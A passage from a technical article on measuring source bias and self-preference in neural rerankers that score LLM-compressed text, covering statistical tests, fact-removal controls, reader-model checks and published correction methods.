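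The remainder also depends on the scale. Some rerankers map their scores to the range from 0 to 1, which would turn the four scores above into about 0.77, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.93. Rewriting then adds 0.05 and extraction adds 0.11. Adding both to 0.77 gives 0.93, so the remainder disappears even though the texts and their order haven't changed. An evaluator should choose the scale before looking at the results, preferably the raw one, and shouldn't claim bias from the remainder alone.

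### How certain the differences are

The four texts answer the same question, so the evaluator can subtract one text's score from another's within each question before averaging. This cancels out the differences between easy and hard questions. The results to report are the mean difference, an interval around it, and the win rate, which is the share of questions where one text scores higher than the other.

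A bootstrap provides the interval. A program draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, keeping all versions of each question together. It then recomputes the mean difference and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Drawing whole questions matters most when a test has several passages per question, because scores for passages from the same question tend to rise and fall together, and a bootstrap that treats them as independent gives an interval that is too narrow.

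The next table continues the example with 200 questions, under two assumptions. The difference in score between any two versions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the four scores for each question vary independently around that question's own level.

| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite over source | 0.3 | 0.16 to 0.44 | 62% |
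| Extract over source | 0.8 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 79% |
| Compression over extract | 0.6 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 73% |
| Compression over source | 1.4 | 1.26 to 1.54 | 92% |
| Remainder | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.50 | – |

An evaluation with only two texts would give the 92 per cent figure. The remainder has the widest interval because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. With 50 questions, that interval would run from −0.09 to 0.69, which is too wide to show that there is a remainder.

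A score difference can be too small to matter and still decide a win, so MacAvaney and colleagues counted small gaps as ties. But an average of wins, losses and ties can hide a split. When they replaced relevant passages with the query itself, a fast BERT-based ranker called EPIC averaged only +0.08, which looks like no preference, yet it scored the query clearly higher in 1,321 of 2,501 cases and clearly lower in 1,129. It is better to report all three counts. MacAvaney and colleagues also tightened their significance threshold to account for the number of tests in each table, and an evaluator who runs every check in this section should do the same.

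### Removing or falsifying the key fact

A relevance score should fall when the answer is removed from a document. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this on dense retrievers with pairs of documents that differed only in their opening sentence. Both openings came from the same article and named the subject of the question, but only one gave the answer. Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa scored the document with the answer clearly higher, but Contriever, which was trained without relevance labels, scored it lower on average.

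The same design works for compressed text. Suppose the compression is "Hedgehogs usually hibernate from November to March." The evaluator removes the fact by replacing it with another true statement from the source, such as "Hedgehogs usually build a nest of leaves for hibernation." Replacing the fact instead of deleting it keeps the length and style about the same. The evaluator falsifies the fact by changing the months to January and May.

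Both changes should also be made to the source passage, because comparing the two texts reveals a bias. If removing the answer lowers the source's score by 1.0 and the compression's by only 0.2, most of the compression's score comes from something other than the answer. That could be LLM wording or words repeated from the question, and this test can't distinguish between them.

Falsifying the fact will probably change either score very little, since a reranker has no source to check against. This isn't a bias towards LLM text, because a false statement written by a person would be just as hard to detect. But if falsified compressions outscore their true sources nearly as often as unaltered ones do, a high win rate is no evidence that the compressor got its facts right.

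### Hiding the question and changing the writer

Running the compressor again without the question shows how much of its score depends on seeing the question. Part of the drop may be a real loss, because a compressor that can't see the question may keep the wrong sentences. The score can also drop because the compressor can no longer copy the question's words, but that doesn't make the compressed text less useful.

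The evaluator can separate the two by giving the compressor a reworded question while the reranker uses the original. In the hedgehog example, the compressor might get "what is the length of a hedgehog's winter sleep?" It should still pick the right sentence, but any wording it copies from its question will no longer match the reranker's. If the score falls while the reader model answers as well as before, the lost points came from matching words. The method depends on a good paraphrase, since a clumsy one could mislead the compressor.

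Comparing human-written summaries with the compressor's tests the effect of authorship when both texts are short. People write the summaries from the same passages, with the same question and length limit as the compressor. If the reranker scores their summaries above the source passages by as much as it does the LLM's, it is responding to condensation. If it scores the LLM's summaries higher than human summaries that blind judges consider equally good, it shows source bias on compressed text, which is more direct evidence than the rewrite control can give.

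This method is expensive, so the sample will usually be small. People and models keep different facts, so a difference in score may reflect selection rather than style. The evaluator also has to make sure the writers don't use an LLM.

### A grid of rerankers and writers

A test with one compressor and one reranker is weak evidence about other pairs. Wang and colleagues ran six dense retrievers on SciFact abstracts rewritten by four different LLMs, and the preference varied with both the retriever and the LLM. The RoBERTa retriever's Relative Δ at NDCG@3, which is negative when a retriever prefers LLM text, was −35.4% with GPT-3.5's rewrites and −12.0% with GPT-4's. coCondenser's was −13.0% with Llama 2's rewrites and +5.0% with GPT-4's. SciFact has only 300 claims, so chance explains some of this variation, but averaged over the six retrievers, the preference was about three times as strong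 for Llama 2 (−13.6%) as for GPT-4 (−4.4%).

None of those retrievers can generate text, so the grid measures source bias. Testing for self-preference in the strict sense requires rerankers from the same model families as the writers, such as rerankers built on Llama and Qwen. The figures below are invented, and each shows how far a reranker scores one family's compressions above the source passages, on average. Because rerankers use different scales, the evaluator first divides each reranker's score differences by their standard deviation.

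| | Compressions by Llama | Compressions by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker built on Llama | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reranker built on Qwen | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Every lead is positive, which by itself may mean that all the compressions are good. Self-preference is the extra lead that a family's text gets from its own reranker:

γ = ½ · [(0.9 − 0.6) − (0.7 − 0.8)] = 0.2

This is the γ in Żatuchin's model, which leaves out any general preference for LLM text, so a γ of zero rules out favouritism within a model family but not source bias. An ordinary BERT cross-encoder is a useful extra row because none of the LLM writers belong to its model family.

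Developers often train one model on another's output, so the evaluator also has to know how each model family was trained. If the Llama compressor had been trained on Qwen's text, γ would understate the effect.

### Why a panel of rerankers may not help

One possible safeguard is to average the results from several rerankers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026) did this to compare search methods on documents about space debris. It had no relevance labels, so it used the rankings of a BGE, a GTE and a Jina reranker as the ground truth. One reason for averaging was that a reranker might favour retrievers from its own developer.

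A panel of rerankers protects against a fault that only one member has, but not against one they all share. If three rerankers each add 0.3 to the score of LLM-written text, their average does too. A majority vote can make the bias worse. If each reranker places a rewrite above an equally good original 65 per cent of the time, and they err independently, the majority favours the rewrite 72 per cent of the time (0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35).

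Shared training data is a likely source of shared faults. Rerankers from different companies often train on MS MARCO, so they learn the same annotators' preferences and perhaps the same sense of what a relevant document looks like. Belo and colleagues don't say what data their three rerankers were trained on. They checked that each could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and accuracy was 94 to 96 per cent. But for the irrelevant passages they used those that a BGE retriever scored lowest, which they acknowledge can be easy to spot. A reranker could pass that check and still favour a particular style.

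Their panel was also limited by the retrieval step, because the three rerankers scored only the top 100 passages that BM25 found for each query. BM25's own top 50 were therefore always in the pool, while a dense retriever got no credit for finding a good passage outside that pool. BM25 came out as one of the two most consistent methods. Adding more rerankers would not have corrected this limit, since they would have scored the same 100 passages.

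The study compared ways of finding source passages, so a preference for LLM-written text was outside its scope, and a panel of rerankers was a reasonable substitute for the missing labels. Someone evaluating a compressor should instead run the rewrite control on each reranker separately before averaging, because rerankers with the same training data can disagree. The BERT and T5 rerankers that disagreed about human-written news summaries were both trained on MS MARCO, and averaging their results would have hidden the disagreement.

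### Checking claims against the source

The remaining checks don't use a reranker. The most direct is to check whether the passages the compressor read support each claim in the compression.

In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) show why neither a ranking nor a relevance judgement can replace it. They had LLMs write short documents for search queries, some by summarising relevant passages and some from the query alone. They then used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check whether the relevant passages supported each sentence. Three crowd workers judged each document's relevance. The table gives results for 53 queries, including the documents' median rank under E5, a dense retriever.

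| Document | Sentences supported by one passage | Sentences supported by up to five | Judged relevant | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from the query alone | 39% | 58% | 100% | 3 |
| GPT-4, from the query alone | 62% | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3, summary of three passages | 91% | 98% | 96% | 4 |
| GPT-4, summary of three passages | 92% | 98% | 98% | 3 |

Documents written without any source ranked at least as high as the summaries, and the crowd workers judged all of them relevant. Only the entailment check distinguished these documents from the summaries.

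An unsupported sentence isn't necessarily false. When Zur and colleagues ran the same check on real relevant passages, the other relevant passages supported only 55 per cent of their sentences when checked one at a time, and 68 per cent when checked in groups of up to five. Real passages contain details that others lack. This doesn't justify unsupported sentences in a compression, because everything in it should come from its sources.

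A checker's result depends on which text it can search. When the checker could also search the top 1,000 BM25 results, the support for GPT-4's unsourced documents rose to 92 per cent, above the 84 per cent for real passages. With enough text to search, a checker will find support for nearly anything that is true or commonly believed. When testing a compression, the checker should see only the passages the compressor had. Looking for a single supporting sentence is too strict, however, as Mody's very low figure suggested.

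Checking whole sentences can also miss errors, since one sentence may contain both a supported claim and an unsupported one. Splitting sentences into claims is safer, as is comparing the checker's verdicts with a person's on a sample. The rewrite control should go through the same check, because an LLM can change a passage's meaning when paraphrasing it.

### Answers from several readers

A faithful compression can still leave out information the reader model needs. To measure this, an evaluation can have reader models answer the same questions with the source passages, the rewrite control, the extract and the compression in turn, and then with no context. It should include at least one weak and one strong reader, because the medical studies showed that a reranker's choice can suit one reader and not another.

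The run without context is easy to skip, but it affects how the other results should be interpreted. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, Zur and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered 41.9 per cent correctly with no passages and 38.3 per cent with five from BM25. Llama 2 answered 33.5 per cent correctly without passages and 35.2 per cent with them. A compression that brought Llama 3 up to 41 per cent would look like an improvement of almost three points over the passages, but the model would still score lower than it did with no context.

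Belo and colleagues tested the opposite case, using questions about space missions whose answers a model is unlikely to know. Llama 3 8B answered 56 of 60 correctly when given the right passage along with four irrelevant ones, and 3 of 60 without any passages. Nearly every correct answer depends on the context, so accuracy will drop if a compressor loses the information needed to answer.

In three of the four failures, the passage held the answer but didn't name the mission. For example, when asked for the size of the solar array on ATHENA, the model replied that the context didn't mention ATHENA, even though the passage gave the size as 30 square metres. A compressor that added the mission's name would help the model, and a higher reranker score for its text would be justified, provided the name came from the source document and wasn't a guess.

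Accuracy figures don't show how many answers changed. If, on 500 questions, replacing the source with its compressed version corrects 40 answers and makes 25 wrong, accuracy rises by three points. But 65 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. The 25 newly wrong answers are also worth reading, since they show what the compressor lost or invented.

If the reranker strongly favours the compression but no reader gains from it, the score has failed to measure usefulness. That alone doesn't establish source bias, because the readers may already have been able to find the answer in the full passages.

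### Blind human judgement

People should judge a sample of the texts in two separate tasks, without knowing who or what wrote them. In the first, they see the question and two texts in random order and choose the more relevant one. In the second, they also see the source passages and mark any claim the passages don't support. The crowd workers in Zur and colleagues' study did only the first kind of task, and had no way to notice that a document had no source.

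The first task works best with extracts and compressions of equal length, because judges can guess which is which when a long passage appears next to a short summary. If the judges prefer the compression in 60 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If the reranker favours the compression in 90 of those pairs, its preferences clearly differ from the judges', and the evaluator can examine the pairs where they differ. Medical or legal texts need judges with the relevant training, because an ordinary reader would find the faulty vaccine summary convincing, and a reranker might also rank it highly.

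Human judges like fluent prose as well, so their agreement with a reranker doesn't prove that both are responding to relevance.

### Correcting the reranker

If the tests find a source bias, three published methods can reduce it, though all three have been tested only on dense retrievers. The table compares them by how much of the average preference remained, regardless of direction. The first and third figures come from the same five datasets and five retrievers, and the second comes from a separate training experiment on 14 datasets.

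| Correction | Preference remaining | Change in ranking quality | Possible with a cross-encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a perplexity effect (CDC) | 65% | −0.8 points on average | Yes, but untested |
| Balancing negatives in training | 47–62% | −1.8 points on average | Yes, by retraining, but untested |
| Removing an embedding direction | 51% | Not reported | No |

CDC, short for Causal Diagnosis and Correction, comes from Wang and colleagues. It uses the β₂ from their two-stage regression, estimated on just 128 passages and their rewrites, to adjust each score:

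corrected score = score − β₂ · perplexity

Because β₂ is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of hard-to-predict text relative to easy-to-predict text. On the pairs used to estimate β₂, it makes rewrites and originals score equally on average by construction, whether or not perplexity caused the original difference in scores.

On other texts the results were uneven. Of the 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, ten ended up favouring human text, and in five of those the new preference was larger than the old one. Ranking quality (NDCG@3) changed by less than two points in 17 of the 18, but the BERT retriever fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on TREC-COVID. Wang and colleagues question whether retrievers should always be corrected towards human text, since a rewrite may be more coherent and easier to read.

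CDC needs only a score and a perplexity, so it would run on any reranker once someone had estimated a new β₂ for it. It is riskier on compressed text, because token pruning can produce garbled output with very high perplexity, and CDC would raise that output's score.

Huang and colleagues balanced the negatives by drawing them from passages labelled relevant to other queries, which lowered the average NDCG@5 from 0.493 to 0.475. Most of the drop came from a few datasets, such as DL19, where the score fell from 0.706 to 0.640, while scores on four others rose slightly. Searching the labelled passages for difficult negatives brought the average back up to 0.478. A cross-encoder could learn from the same negatives, but anyone using a finished reranker such as bge-reranker-large would have to train a new one.

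The last method leaves the retriever as it is and edits the passage vectors. Huang and colleagues averaged the shift from human to LLM text over 1,100 pairs, none of them from the dataset under test, and scaled it to length one. Calling that direction n, they replaced each passage vector v with

v′ = v − (v · n) n

which removes the part of v that points along n. This left 14 per cent of the preference in ANCE but 67 per cent in DRAGON. It also worked on rewrites by Qwen3, reducing the preference in 23 of 25 combinations. Without ranking results after the edit, there is no way to tell how much useful information went with it.

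A cross-encoder has no passage vector to edit, and removing a direction from its final vector z would be a new method that needs its own tests.

An evaluation of a compressor can also keep the same reranker and change the baseline, which doesn't reduce ranking quality. In the worked example, the compression scores 1.4 higher than its source and 1.1 higher than the rewrite control. The 1.1 lead allows for the effect of LLM wording on a full-length passage. It would still overstate the compression's advantage if LLM wording has a larger effect on short texts, which the rewritten extract can measure.
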